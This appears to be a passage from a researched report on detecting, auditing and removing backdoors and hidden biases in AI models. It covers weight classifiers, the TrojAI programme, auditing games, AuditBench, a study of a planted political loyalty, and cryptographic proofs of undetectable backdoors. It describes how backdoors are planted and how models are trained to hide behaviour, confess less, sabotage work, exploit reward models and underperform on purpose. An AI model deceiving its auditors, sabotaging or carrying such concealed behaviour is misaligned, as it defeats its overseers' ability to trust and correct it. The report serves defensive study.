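Investigators can also train a classifier on the weights of many models known to be clean or altered. The classifier learns which statistical features separate the two groups and uses them to classify new models. The detector for Lazarus edits works this way. Such a classifier needs many examples and may fail on attacks that differ from them. Khilar cites a study that used 400 clean and 100 poisoned adapters for each model, and another in which the AUC fell from 1.00 on models with 1.5 billion weights to 0.65 on models with 7 billion.

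IARPA, the research agency of the American intelligence services, tested such methods over several years in its TrojAI programme. It started the programme in 2020 to detect backdoors in finished models, and later extended it to removing them. Outside teams submitted detectors, and evaluators ran them on models the teams had not seen.

Reese and colleagues conclude that weight analysis is fast and works best on small models when investigators have a set of reference models. On large, complex models, the signs of a backdoor become statistically insignificant. Trigger reconstruction takes more computing power but was "arguably the most successful approach" in the programme's competitions, especially as the models grew. Methods that worked for images often failed for language unless they were substantially changed.

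The programme also found triggers that nobody had planted. A model trained on images in which cows usually stand on grass may learn to treat grass as evidence of a cow, and an attacker could exploit that shortcut just like a deliberate backdoor. A working trigger is therefore a real weakness, but it doesn't prove that someone tampered with the model.

The report calls traditional detection methods obsolete and computationally infeasible for large language models, because there are so many possible inputs and because a trigger can be an abstract idea or the context of a conversation. Microsoft's scanner, published less than two weeks later, suggests that this is overstated when the trigger is a fixed phrase, but the evidence so far supports the report on abstract triggers.

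### Biases without a fixed trigger or response

Many backdoors have no trigger phrase to reconstruct. *Lethe* (2025), a study of how to clean altered models, describes attacks in which the trigger is a topic, a meaning or a writing style. *You Are the Trigger* (2026) cites others in which the trigger is several short strings scattered across a conversation, or even the act of fine-tuning the model.

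*Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) tested whether a model would leak a condition of this kind. The model's backdoor responded to messages that were obsessive about Harry Potter. Only one of the 512 texts the model wrote freely had anything to do with the backdoor, so a scanner that looks for recurring fragments would have had almost no relevant text to analyze.

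The altered mortgage assistant, which recommends the first lender 70% of the time instead of 50%, would be even harder to detect. It might leak its poisoned examples, but they would look like ordinary advice, with no odd phrase to notice. Attention patterns would help little, because the lenders' names are supposed to affect the answer. Entropy would hardly change either, falling from 1 bit for an even choice between two names to 0.88 bits for a 70–30 choice. A fixed response, by comparison, has an entropy of nearly zero.

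The scanner's final step would probably miss the bias as well. It checks for answers that become nearly identical or code that becomes less secure, and this bias would cause neither. Bullwinkel and colleagues say that other researchers could add tests for other behaviour, but a test for this bias would have to compare how the assistant recommends the two lenders. Anyone who knew to write that test could ask the model about the lenders without using the scanner.

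Most research on detection also uses backdoors that work nearly every time. In TrojAI's official test set for one round of language models, every altered model had a trigger that worked more than 95% of the time. Reese and colleagues point out that an attacker may accept a much lower success rate if many people use the model, and that a less reliable backdoor may leave weaker signs. High detection rates on reliable backdoors are therefore weak evidence that the same methods would detect a lean of 20 percentage points.

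A reference copy makes tampering easier to detect because the investigator can look for any change instead of a particular kind of misbehaviour. If the company hasn't authorised any training, any difference is suspicious. If it has recently fine-tuned the assistant on mortgage questions, both the bias and the legitimate training would involve lenders, and they might be very hard to tell apart.

### When few models are altered

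Suppose a public site holds 100,000 checkpoints, and attackers have altered one in a thousand. The site runs the detector that Zeng and colleagues built for Lazarus edits, which caught 91.4% of edited checkpoints and wrongly flagged 9.7% of clean ones. Even if all the alterations are Lazarus edits, the detector will flag about 91 of the 100 altered checkpoints and 9,690 of the 99,900 clean ones. The probability that a flagged checkpoint is altered is

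$$\frac{0.914 \times 0.001}{0.914 \times 0.001 + 0.097 \times 0.999} \approx 0.009$$

Fewer than 1% of the flagged checkpoints are altered, so staff would have to investigate about 107 of them to find one. The share is low because clean checkpoints far outnumber altered ones. Even if the detector caught every altered checkpoint, only about 1% of the flags would be correct at the same false-positive rate. Reducing the false-positive rate to 1% would raise the share to about 8%.

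The false-positive rate would have to be about 0.09% for half the flags to be correct. Researchers would need to test more than 3,000 clean models without a false alarm to be reasonably confident of a rate that low. Zeng and colleagues tested 31, and Bullwinkel and colleagues tested 13.

A second test can help a lot if it makes different mistakes from the first. GPT-6 Astra, one of the AI auditors in Zeng and colleagues' study, flagged 83 of 114 edited checkpoints and one of 103 clean ones. If the site had Astra audit only the checkpoints that the first detector had flagged, Astra would flag about 67 altered ones and 94 clean ones, so about 41% of the remaining flags would be correct. It would miss about 25 altered checkpoints that the first detector had caught. At up to two hours per audit, the work could take nearly 20,000 hours of computing.

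The 41% is probably too high. It assumes that the two tests make mistakes independently, but Zeng and colleagues chose some of the detector's measurements by studying how language models recognised edited checkpoints, so an unusual but harmless neuron could cause a false alarm in both. One false alarm among 103 clean checkpoints is also consistent with an actual false-alarm rate of about 5%, which would reduce the share of correct flags to about 12%.

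When a checkpoint is supposed to be an exact copy of a published model, comparing it with a reference copy can eliminate false alarms. Subtracting one set of weights from the other leaves only zeros if the copy is genuine, so staff can clear it without any statistical judgement. Fine-tuned checkpoints will still differ from the reference, and somebody will have to work out why.

The value of a flag also depends on what the investigator already knows. A company that has just found an intruder with write access to its model registry might reasonably put the chance that its model was altered at 50%. If the same detector then flagged the model, that probability would rise to about 90%.

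## Questioning a model to find a hidden bias

An auditor can look for a hidden bias by questioning a model and judging its answers. This requires only the ability to send messages, unlike comparing the model statistically with a reference copy or inspecting its weights. But the auditor has to ask something that brings out the bias and then recognise the bias in the answer.

The simplest approach is to ask the model directly. An auditor might ask the mortgage assistant whether it favours any lender. This can work surprisingly well if the model hasn't been trained to conceal its bias. Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026), in *AuditBench*, planted hidden behaviours in dozens of models and found that many readily disclosed them when asked. Further training made such disclosures much rarer, and an attacker could add the same training, so a denial is weak evidence that a model is unbiased.

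An auditor can use matched questions to look for a hidden bias without relying on the model's honesty. The auditor describes two loans with identical rates, fees and terms, gives each a different lender's name, and asks the model which is better. The auditor then swaps the names and asks again. If the model picks the same lender's loan more often in both arrangements, only the lender's name can explain the preference.

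An automated auditor is an AI model that plays the user. The best known is Petri, which Anthropic released in 2025. It turns a short written scenario into a multi-turn conversation, and another model scores the transcript. Petri's standard scenarios mostly involve serious misconduct such as sabotage. In *Distill to Detect*, Talaei, Chinta and colleagues (2026) had to write new instructions and scoring rules to use Petri to test for ordinary preferences.

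### Broad bias and the dispute over neutrality

Banerjee and Aarne call broad political bias "straightforward to detect" because it appears without a trigger. They cite tests that OpenAI and Anthropic have published for political bias in their own models, and an evaluation of DeepSeek's models by the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a US government body. In their view, OpenAI's test and the State Department's CCP-Narrative-Bench, named after the Chinese Communist Party, can reliably identify systematic bias. They see the main obstacle as institutional, and want the US government to hire its own evaluators and require neutrality in the AI systems it buys.

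Talaei and colleagues point out that any test built around fixed categories will miss a bias outside them. A test of political bias, for example, contains no questions about mortgage lenders. If a test is published, an attacker with a private copy of the model can retrain that copy until it passes. When a company tests its own model, outsiders have to trust the company, which is one reason Banerjee and Aarne want independent oversight.

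Evaluators also have to decide what counts as neutral, which Banerjee and Aarne concede is partly a matter of judgement. This complicates their proposal that the government require neutrality, since someone would have to define it in the contract.

Matched questions avoid the problem only when the things they compare are alike. The assistant should treat two loans with the same terms equally. But two political parties never have identical records, and a model that describes one party's tax plan as more expensive may be right.

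An operator worried about tampering can avoid much of the dispute over what counts as neutral, because it only needs to know whether the model has changed. If the approved version called a party's tax plan expensive in 40% of its answers and the current version does so in 60%, the operator can tell that something has changed without deciding which figure is fairer.

### How many conversations a rare bias takes

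A bias that appears only under a certain condition is much harder to find. Suppose a model shows some behaviour in a share $p$ of conversations, and an auditor holds $n$ of them. The probability that none of them shows the behaviour is $(1-p)^n$. To reduce this to 5%, the auditor needs

$$n = \frac{\ln 0.05}{\ln(1-p)} \approx \frac{3}{p}$$

conversations, since ln 0.05 is about −3 and ln(1 − *p*) is about −*p* when *p* is small. If the behaviour occurs in one conversation in 10,000, the auditor needs about 30,000 conversations for a 95% chance of seeing it at least once. An audit of 2,100 conversations would have a 19% chance. If those 2,100 showed nothing, the auditor could only conclude that the behaviour probably occurs in fewer than one conversation in 700.

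Even 30,000 may be too few, because the formula only works if the auditor recognises the behaviour on sight. Suppose the mortgage assistant favours the first lender only when self-employed customers ask about the two lenders, which happens in one conversation in 10,000. A single recommendation of that lender looks like ordinary advice, so the auditor would need about 50 of these conversations to detect a rise from 50% to 70% in how often the assistant recommends it. Finding 50 by random sampling would take about 500,000 conversations.

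An auditor who thought of posing as a self-employed customer could get the same evidence from about 50 conversations. The value of $p$ depends on the questions as well as the model, so a good guess about the condition can greatly reduce the number of conversations needed. But an automated auditor could hold 30,000 conversations about variations on the same few scenarios and never meet the condition.

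### Lamerton and Roger's test of a narrow loyalty

In May 2026, Lamerton and Roger published a study that measured how much an auditor's prior knowledge helps. They used three sizes of Alibaba's Qwen-2.5, with 1.5, 7 and 32 billion weights. They had trained these models to encourage extreme acts in support of one politician, but only with users whose own extreme views would help that politician.

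The behaviour appeared in about 70% of the test conversations that met the condition, whatever the model's size. When the user supported a different politician, it appeared at most once in 100 conversations. At a 70% rate, an auditor who recreated the condition well would need three conversations for a 95% chance of seeing the behaviour.

The auditors in the study rarely managed to recreate it. Lamerton and Roger gave them five levels of knowledge and tried five ways of questioning the models with prepared prompts:

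- asking about the loyalty directly;
- writing the first words of the model's answer and letting it continue;
- doing the same in what looked like the model's private notes;
- giving the model plain text to continue, outside the chat format;
- letting the model write the user's messages as well as its own.

Each method produced 30 answers per model at each level. The table combines the five methods and counts only detections that the researchers confirmed by hand.

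| What the auditors knew | 1.5 billion | 7 billion | 32 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Models can have hidden aims | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Models can have secret loyalties | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| The condition, but not the politician | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| The politician, but not the condition | 4.7% | 3.3% | 6.0% |
| Both | 4.7% | 13.3% | 16.7% |

When the auditors knew the politician but not the condition, the best result for any single method was 17% (five of 30 answers), from asking the 7-billion-parameter model directly. With so few answers, the true rate could be anywhere from 7% to 34%. Knowing the condition but not the politician didn't help.

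An AI judge flagged 106 answers across all the models, but the researchers confirmed only 71 when they checked by hand. Models questioned this way often invent hidden aims, perhaps because the question suggests that they should have one, so a confession is weak evidence unless the details are right. None of the unaltered models produced a confirmed detection at any level.

Petri did little better in Lamerton and Roger's tests, which ran 20 audits per model at each level. Its scores mostly failed to separate altered models from unaltered ones until the auditor knew both the politician and the condition. When the auditor knew both, people reading the transcripts saw the planted behaviour in 40% to 50% of the audits of altered models. But they also saw similar behaviour in 70% of the audits of the smallest unaltered model, which apparently went along with extreme users anyway.

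Changing only the politician's name gave clearer evidence. When the researchers repeated the Petri audits of the 7-billion-parameter model with four other politicians, the actual target of the bias scored higher on three of Petri's four measures. The prepared prompts revealed the behaviour 18% of the time with the target's name and 4% to 8% of the time with the others. An auditor who suspects a particular bias can therefore test for it by asking questions that differ only in the name.

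An auditor who doesn't already suspect a particular bias would have to try many combinations of beneficiary and condition. Testing 200 possible beneficiaries under 50 possible conditions, with 20 conversations for each pair, would take 200,000 conversations. Lamerton and Roger consider this brute-force search too expensive even for a fairly modest list. A large AI company might be able to afford it, but the search would still fail if the right pair were missing from the list.

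The low detection rates may make the attack look more effective than it was. Lamerton and Roger trained three more versions of the 7-billion-parameter model on data that was mostly ordinary conversations. These versions showed the loyalty in 56% to 65% of the researchers' own test conversations, but in only three of 300 Petri audits. The loyalty seems to have depended on the conversation resembling the training examples, so it might also have failed to appear with many of the users an attacker wanted to reach. The researchers expect that better training data could make it more reliable. That would help the attacker, but it would probably also make the loyalty easier for auditors to trigger.

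The behaviour was also easy to recognise once it appeared, because encouraging political violence is shocking even in a single transcript. A slight preference for one lender would be harder to recognise from one transcript, although an auditor is more likely to ask about mortgages than to pose as a political extremist.

### What monitoring the training data found

Lamerton and Roger had more success examining the training data than the models. They gave Claude Haiku 4.5, a small Anthropic model, 100 random conversations from each of three training mixtures. They asked it to rate each conversation from 1 (completely fine) to 5 (very concerning), without telling it what to look for.

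| Poisoned share of the data | Poisoned conversations expected in the sample | Conversations rated 5 | Rated 5 and poisoned |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12.5% | 12 or 13 | 7 | 5 |
| 6.25% | 6 | 5 | 3 |
| 3.125% | 3 | 3 | 1 |

Lamerton and Roger recommend this kind of monitoring as a primary line of defence, because one correct detection is enough to start an investigation. That is reasonable for an owner who trains on outside data, but the monitor's results are less reassuring when poisoned conversations are rarer. If the three samples contained the expected numbers, the monitor gave its highest rating to 9 of about 22 poisoned conversations and 6 of about 278 ordinary ones.

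Souly and colleagues planted a backdoor with as few as 50 to 90 poisoned examples among 100,000. In a set like that with 90 poisoned examples, the monitor would flag about 37 of them, along with roughly 2,200 harmless ones. A random sample of 100 examples from the full set would usually contain no poisoned ones.

The monitor's target was also easy to detect. The monitor would probably give its lowest rating to an example that recommended one of two equally good lenders. Lamerton and Roger warn that subliminal methods could evade data monitoring entirely. If an attacker retrains a stolen copy elsewhere, the owner never sees the training data.

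### Auditing games

In an auditing game, one team plants a behaviour in a model and other teams try to find it without being told what it is. Marks and colleagues ran the best-known game in 2025. They trained a model to exploit flaws in reward models, the programs that score a chatbot's answers during training, and to hide that it was doing so. Four human teams had different kinds of access to the model, and three found the planted behaviour.

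According to Lamerton and Roger, direct questioning never worked in that game under realistic conditions, but tools that examine the model's internal activity could recover the objective. Some indirect prompts also helped. The researchers found that 1.2% of samples revealed something about the flaws when they had the model write the user's next message, compared with 11.4% when they had it continue a third-person description of an assistant.

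Those indirect prompts may not work on a model trained differently. Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues (2025), in *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism*, recreated the model from Meta's Llama 3.3 70B. At first, the copy would explain when questioned why it had recommended documentaries and restated a percentage as odds. After they trained it not to confess, it almost never did, even when the questioner already knew the secret, and both indirect prompts failed.

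The replication team then used a sparse autoencoder, a tool that separates a model's internal activity into features that people can try to interpret. One feature was active when the model exploited the flaws. But the team already knew what to look for, and is unsure whether this feature would have helped auditors who didn't.

AI investigators have also played the original game. In *Building and Evaluating Alignment Auditing Agents*, Bricken, Wang and colleagues (2025) gave an investigator chat access to the model, data analysis and tools for examining its internals. The investigator found the objective in 13% of attempts. It often failed because it settled on an early theory and stopped considering others. Running many investigators in parallel and combining their findings raised the rate to 42%.

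In a test at Anthropic, Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026, *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*) trained three versions of Claude to sabotage the company's work and mixed them with two harmless ones. A researcher working with the program Petri classified all five correctly within two hours. Petri's own report and average scores exposed only one of the three saboteurs. Petri had recorded clear evidence against the other two, including statements of their intent, but its summary of about 2,100 transcripts left that evidence out. The researcher found it by reading the highest-scoring transcripts.

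This test was easier because nobody had trained the sabotaging models to hide, though even the harmless models behaved worse than Anthropic's released ones, which made it harder. Any company that relies on an automated audit should still have someone read the most suspicious transcripts.

### Which kinds of access help

AuditBench allows a more systematic comparison than a single game. Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues built 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, including a subtle preference for Russia's interests in policy discussions. An AI investigator examined each model 16 times with each set of tools. It made ten guesses at the end of each attempt, and the attempt succeeded if any of them was right.

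| What the investigator could use | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Ordinary chat | 35.5% |
| Chat and a tool that pushes the model's internal activity towards honesty | 22.3% |
| Chat and transcripts from Petri's standard scenarios | 30.9% |
| Chat and control over the form of the prompt | 34.5% to 35.0% |
| The same control, with another model writing many varied prompts | 51.6% to 58.0% |

An investigator with control over the form of the prompt could write the start of the model's answer, have the model continue plain text, or have it write the user's messages. These options helped only when a second model produced the prompts in bulk, because the investigator seldom used them well by itself. In two-thirds of the attempts where plain-text continuation was available, the investigator never tried it.

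Having the model write the user's messages was especially good at revealing one conditional bias. Some of the models gave only positive feedback to Anthropic's researchers and behaved normally with everyone else. The investigator rarely discovered this through chat. But when the models wrote the user's messages, they produced users who said they worked at Anthropic, and the investigator followed up on that clue. On the easier versions, the investigator then succeeded in 14 or 15 of 16 attempts. A company that runs the model itself can use this method, but a customer using an ordinary chat window usually can't.

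Access to the models' internals gave mixed results. It raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% on the easiest group of models, which had learned their behaviour from documents describing it and were trained less strongly against confessing. On models trained more strongly against confessing, internal tools did slightly worse on average than chat alone. In *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models*, Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues (2025) found internal tools most effective in one of their settings, where the task was to guess a secret that a model knew. AuditBench also cites *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* by Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025), a game in which questioning from outside was not enough to identify models that deliberately underperformed.

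The hardest models in AuditBench were trained on example conversations and then given the stronger training against confessing. They are probably the closest to what a careful attacker would build, and on them no tool improved on chat by more than 2.1 percentage points. The benchmark may overstate what an auditor could achieve, because it allows a generous ten guesses. Every model also has a hidden behaviour, so the results don't show how often an investigator would accuse a clean one.

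A copy of the original model helped much more in experiments by Talaei and colleagues, who gave a small Llama model a hidden preference for owls or for the soft drink Fanta. The preference appeared when someone asked about animals or drinks, but not in unrelated conversations. Petri, with instructions adapted to look for preferences, identified the owl preference in 37% of sessions and the Fanta preference in 33%.

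Their method makes the bias louder before anyone asks questions. They attach a small set of trainable values to the original model and train only those values to imitate the suspect model's token probabilities on unrelated prompts. If $\Delta$ is the total difference between the two models' scores, they assume that

$$\Delta = \Delta_{\text{bias}} + \Delta_{\text{rest}}$$

where the bias pushes consistently towards certain words and the rest is a scattered collection of small changes that partly hides it. The attachment is too small to copy everything, so it learns mostly the consistent part. The imitation then shows the bias more openly than the suspect does. Petri's success rate rose to 70% for owls and 100% for Fanta.

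Larger attachments, which can also copy the concealing changes, did much worse. When a full-sized model was trained to imitate the suspect, detection of the owl preference fell to 17%. The favourable results are also partly due to how the researchers planted the bias. They trained the model to imitate a copy of itself that had instructions to favour owls or Fanta, and their attachment affects the model in much the same way as such instructions. They report that the method also works on another model family and after further training, but an attacker could plant a bias quite differently.

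More realistic tests may help with models that behave differently when they seem to be tested. In *Measuring and improving coding audit realism with deployment resources*, Kissane, MacDiarmid and Roger (2026) gave Petri real system prompts, tools and code. This made its transcripts much harder to distinguish from real use, raising the "realism win rate" from 4.6% to 32.8%. The rate of the misbehaviour they were auditing for didn't change significantly.

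Having a copy of the original model therefore helped most in these studies, followed by being able to control the form of the prompt and try many variations. Knowing whom a model might favour also helped, and this is the only one of these advantages that a customer with an ordinary chat window can have. The mortgage company could have all three, and could start with the lenders that would gain most from a biased assistant.

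## Proofs that some backdoors cannot be found

Cryptographers have proved that no auditor with realistic computing power, however skilled, could find certain backdoors, provided that some well-studied mathematical problems are as hard to solve as they seem. The proofs rely on a precise definition of "undetectable" and cover less than the word suggests.

### A guessing game

The definition describes a game between a challenger and a tester:

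1. The challenger tosses a coin to decide whether to produce a clean model or a backdoored one.
2. The challenger gives the tester the model without revealing the result of the toss.
3. The tester examines the model and guesses which kind it is.

A tester who guesses blindly is right half the time. The tester's advantage measures any improvement on that:

$$\text{advantage} = |\,2\Pr[\text{correct}] - 1\,|$$

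A tester's advantage is 0 for blind guessing, 0.02 for being right 51% of the time, and 1 for always being right. A backdoor is undetectable if every efficient tester's advantage shrinks towards zero as the attacker increases a security parameter, such as the length of a secret key. A tester is efficient if its computing time grows no faster than some fixed power of that parameter. The tester may know exactly how the attack works, but not the attacker's key or random choices. Someone with unlimited time could still find the backdoor, for instance by trying every key.

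In the black-box version of the game, the tester can only send the model inputs and read its answers. In the white-box version, the tester also sees all the weights.

### A signature as the trigger

*Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) describes a hypothetical bank that hires an outside company to train a model for approving loans. The company builds in a backdoor, then secretly sells applicants instructions for changing a few insignificant digits in their application so that the model approves it.

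A simple version of the backdoor uses a checksum. The attacker divides the numbers in an application into, say, 128 groups and secretly chooses "odd" or "even" for each. The backdoor activates only if the count of non-negative numbers in every group matches the choice for that group. An ordinary application has a 1 in 2<sup>128</sup> chance of activating it, while the attacker can activate it by changing the signs of at most 128 numbers. But anyone who examines the network can read the pattern and use it too.

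A digital signature solves this problem for the attacker, who keeps the private key and builds only the public-key check into the model. The altered model $\tilde h$ treats each input as having three parts: the main content $w$, one bit $y$ that encodes the answer the attacker wants, and a space $\sigma$ for a signature. If $h$ is the original model, then

$$\tilde h(w,y,\sigma) = \begin{cases} (-1)^y & \text{if } \sigma \text{ is a valid signature of } (w,y) \\ h(w,y,\sigma) & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

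The proof works by contradiction. Suppose an efficient tester could find an input for which the two models give different outputs. That input must contain a valid signature, because otherwise the altered model gives the same output as the original. The tester would therefore have forged a signature without the private key, which a secure signature scheme makes practically impossible. Any input the tester can find therefore produces the same output from both models, so comparing outputs cannot show which model was altered.

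This works for any model whose inputs have room for a signature. It assumes only that secure signatures exist, which follows if some functions are easy to compute but hard to reverse. Seeing triggered applications doesn't help anyone make new ones, because a signature for one application is not valid for another.

However, the result covers only black-box testing, in which the tester can run the network but not read its weights. Someone who reads the weights can't activate the backdoor without the key, but may notice that the network contains a signature check, which Goldwasser and colleagues don't try to hide. They also show how to rebuild any network so that further training by gradient descent, the usual method, doesn't change it. That would protect the backdoor, but a customer might well become suspicious if fine-tuning had no effect.

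### Tampering only with the random numbers

The white-box results in the same paper cover much simpler models. One is a network with a single hidden layer of cosines, which classifies an input $x$ by the sign of a sum:

$$h(x) = \operatorname{sign}\Big(\sum_i w_i \cos\big(2\pi(g_i \cdot x + b_i)\big)\Big)$$

The trainer draws the values $g_i$ and $b_i$ at random and never adjusts them. Training sets only the output weights $w_i$.

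A malicious trainer can follow this procedure exactly on the agreed data and cheat only when drawing the random numbers. The $g_i$ look like ordinary random noise, but adding a secret key to any input shifts every cosine by about half a cycle. This reverses each cosine's sign and therefore the model's answer.

A tester who could efficiently tell these numbers from honest ones could also solve certain problems about lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions. Cryptographers believe these problems are hard even for quantum computers and base new encryption methods on them. The backdoor therefore stays hidden even from a tester who sees the weights, the training data and the random numbers. A second construction covers networks whose single hidden layer is of another common type.

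The drawback of this secrecy for the attacker is that the key is the same for every input, so anyone who sees one application before and after the change can subtract the original from the altered version and reuse the difference. Goldwasser and colleagues leave open whether a backdoor can be both hidden in the weights and impossible to copy this way. They also don't know whether these backdoors would survive ordinary training, which adjusts every layer.

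The bank could supply the random numbers itself and demand a mathematical proof that the trainer used them. Producing the proof takes considerably more computing than training alone. This approach also works only if the bank specifies the training method, and a bank that hires outside experts may want them to choose the method.

### The 2026 extension

In May 2026, Choudhary, Patlan and colleagues (2026), in *Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters*, extended the white-box approach to image classifiers of standard designs that somebody has already trained. Their attack changes only the last layers, in which every neuron receives all of the previous layer's outputs. If $w$ is the list of weights leading into one neuron, the attack replaces it with

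$$\tilde w = w + \eta + \xi s$$

Here $\eta$ is a little random noise on every weight, $s$ is a secret direction whose entries are mostly zero, and $\xi$ is a random number that sets how far the weights move along $s$. In a layer with 512 inputs, $s$ might have 22 non-zero entries, and there are about 2 × 10<sup>38</sup> ways to choose their positions. The trigger is a faint pattern that the attacker adds to a picture. It pushes the model's internal representation of the picture along $s$, the altered neurons amplify that push, and the last layer turns it into the label the attacker wants.

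Choudhary and colleagues add the noise for the sake of the proof, which compares the backdoored model with a clean reference that has the noise but not the secret direction. Telling the two apart amounts to a problem called sparse PCA, which involves deciding whether a set of random lists of numbers varies slightly more along some unknown direction with few non-zero entries. Mathematicians believe that no efficient method can do this when the extra variation is weak enough. The proof also requires the original classifier to be confident about nearly all pictures, so that noise alone doesn't change its labels. In the experiments, the reference gave the same label as the original for 97.2% to almost 100% of pictures.

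The team tested three network designs on pictures of everyday objects (CIFAR-10), house numbers (SVHN) and traffic signs (GTSRB). All figures are percentages, averaged over ten runs. The last column gives the trigger's success rate after 20 rounds of fine-tuning on a small set of clean pictures.

| Pictures | Network | Original accuracy | Altered accuracy | Trigger success | After fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
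| CIFAR-10 | ConvNet | 80.2 | 74.1 | 99.5 | over 99 |
| CIFAR-10 | ResNet-18 | 86.8 | 78.3 | 93.5 | 40.3 |
| CIFAR-10 | ViT | 97.5 | 97.3 | 99.6 | over 99 |
| SVHN | ConvNet | 91.1 | 85.2 | 75.5 | 71.1 |
| SVHN | ResNet-18 | 94.3 | 85.2 | 80.4 | 3.1 |
| SVHN | ViT | 96.9 | 95.5 | 95.5 | 63.6 |
| GTSRB | ConvNet | 88.7 | 80.8 | 75.0 | 4.9 |
| GTSRB | ResNet-18 | 94.4 | 87.4 | 60.8 | 21.9 |
| GTSRB | ViT | 98.0 | 97.6 | 70.8 | 56.2 |

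Two of the three detectors the team tried were no better than chance. Neural Cleanse flagged 30 of the 90 altered models and 31 of the 90 references, and FeatureRE flagged 29 altered models and 28 references. UNICORN did somewhat better, flagging 28 altered models and 15 references, a gap probably too large to be luck.

An ordinary accuracy test might have done better than any of them. The altered ResNet-18 models lost between 7 and 9 percentage points of accuracy, while the references lost almost none from the noise alone, so anyone who knew the original's accuracy could have picked out many of the altered ones. The ViT models lost at most 1.4 points and would have been much harder to pick out this way. The ResNet-18 result doesn't contradict the theorem, which describes what happens as layers grow ever wider and gives no figure for any particular width. But it means the proof guarantees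 little about networks of the size the team tested.

### What a recorded hash still reveals

Even where these proofs apply, a company can still notice that a file has changed. In the game, the tester has to decide whether a model is clean without a record of the approved file. If an attacker takes the mortgage company's model and returns it with one of these backdoors, the file's hash will no longer match the recorded one.

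A reference copy is less useful if the company only compares answers, because the signature backdoor is designed so that no efficient tester can find a question that the two models answer differently. Subtracting one model's weights from the other's would reveal the change. The proof by Choudhary and colleagues applies even if the tester knows the original weights, but it concerns only whether the tester can distinguish a change that contains the secret direction from harmless noise. A company that authorised no change doesn't need to make that distinction.

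The bank in the loan example has no such protection, because its model came from the attacker and there is no earlier clean file to compare it with.

### Removing a backdoor without finding it

*Oblivious Defense in ML Models* (Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues, 2024) explains how a defender might remove a backdoor that nobody can detect, comparing this to people washing their hands without first checking them for germs.

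The method comes from older work on correcting faulty programs. Suppose a program adds numbers on a fixed range, starting again from zero when it passes the end, and gives wrong answers for a random 15% of inputs. To add $x$ and $y$ safely, the user picks a random number $u$, asks the program for $x + u$ and $y - u$, then has it add the two results. Each of the three steps has a 15% chance of error, so the final answer is wrong at most 45% of the time. Repeating this with new random numbers and taking the most common answer makes an error very unlikely, even though the user never finds out which inputs were faulty.

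The same idea works for a model that predicts a number, if the right answers lie close to a linear function of the inputs. To check the prediction for a suspicious input, the defender picks two random points on a straight line with it, runs the model on both, and extends the line through their values. The defender repeats this many times and takes the median. An attacker can corrupt the model's output for the suspicious input and everything near it, but can't corrupt most random points without ruining the model's general accuracy. But small errors at the random points can grow roughly in proportion to the number of input variables.

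Goldwasser and colleagues prove similar results for polynomials and for a class of functions that includes shallow decision trees. Their only assumption about the supplied model is that it has good average accuracy, which the defender can measure. But the right answers must also follow a simple mathematical pattern, and the inputs must have a known distribution. Nobody has identified such a pattern for mortgage advice. The researchers call their results preliminary evidence that the approach could work for real systems.

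### Catching the trigger in use

A defender could also wait until someone tries to use the backdoor. *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation* (Christiano, Hilton and colleagues, 2024) studies a game in which the defender receives a model and one input and must say whether that input is the trigger. The attacker first chooses a clean model. A challenger then picks a trigger at random, and the attacker must change the model's answer on that trigger while changing no more than a fraction $\varepsilon$ of its answers overall. If the attacker could also choose the trigger, the defender might have no way to tell which of two models was the original.

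The defender asks the model about a small random set of other inputs and uses the answers to predict its answer to the suspicious one. The defender repeats this and rejects the input if most of the predictions disagree with the model's actual answer. With unlimited computing time, this works if $\varepsilon$ is much smaller than $1/d$, where $d$ is the VC dimension, the largest number of inputs that models of that kind can label in every possible combination. If $d$ were 70 billion for a model with 70 billion weights, the guarantee would cover only backdoors that affect far fewer than one input in 70 billion.

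Whether defenders with limited time can protect a model depends on what kind of model it is. An efficient defence exists for any kind that an efficient program can learn from examples. For decision trees, if all inputs are equally likely, the defence takes no longer than running the tree once. But under certain cryptographic assumptions, no efficient defence works for all reasonably sized logic circuits. Neural networks can imitate such circuits, so no efficient defence works for every network that an attacker might write. Networks produced by ordinary training may be easier to defend.

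### How much of this applies to language models

An attacker probably can't create a cryptographic backdoor just by poisoning training data. Kaneko (2026), in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*, considers attacks that convey the trigger rule only through the labels on the training examples. The attack fails if the rule is too hard for the model to learn. If the model can learn it, a defender with as many labelled examples can run the same training and learn it too.

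Kaneko tested this on four language models with 7 to 9 billion weights, using sequences of 16 numbers. When the rule depended on the number in one secret position, the backdoored models followed it with 86% to 94% accuracy, and the defender's models reconstructed it with 85% to 93% accuracy. When it depended on a secret weighted sum of all 16 numbers, neither the backdoored models nor the defender's did better than chance. But the defender needs examples already labelled as triggered or harmless, and an operator who suspects nothing has none, so a poisoned model can still escape detection in practice.

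Someone who can write the weights directly has more options. Kaneko cites Draguns and colleagues (2024), who built cryptographic checks into a transformer's weights so that nobody without the key could trigger the hidden behaviour. According to Choudhary and colleagues, Kalavasis and colleagues designed undetectable backdoors for language models using a method of scrambling programs that is still impractical. Choudhary's team tested its own attack only on images and left open whether suitable triggers exist for text.

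The signature backdoor is the closest to a practical threat, because it needs no special kind of model and many customers can only send the model questions. An attacker could use it to get refunds from a shop's chatbot by typing the signed message themselves. It would not work for a hidden bias in the mortgage assistant, because the bias has to affect ordinary customers, who wouldn't type a signed message. A tester could ask any question that triggers the bias for those customers, so the proof doesn't show that the bias is undetectable.

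## Recovering from a tampered model

A company that discovers tampering can clean the altered model, by training or editing the hidden behaviour out of it, or replace it with a copy it trusts. Replacement is usually simpler if the company has such a copy. Cleaning matters more to someone who downloaded a fine-tuned model from a stranger and never had the original, or to a developer whose only clean copy is an early checkpoint. Retraining from that checkpoint is expensive, so the developer would have good reason to try cleaning first.

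### The Sleeper Agents experiment

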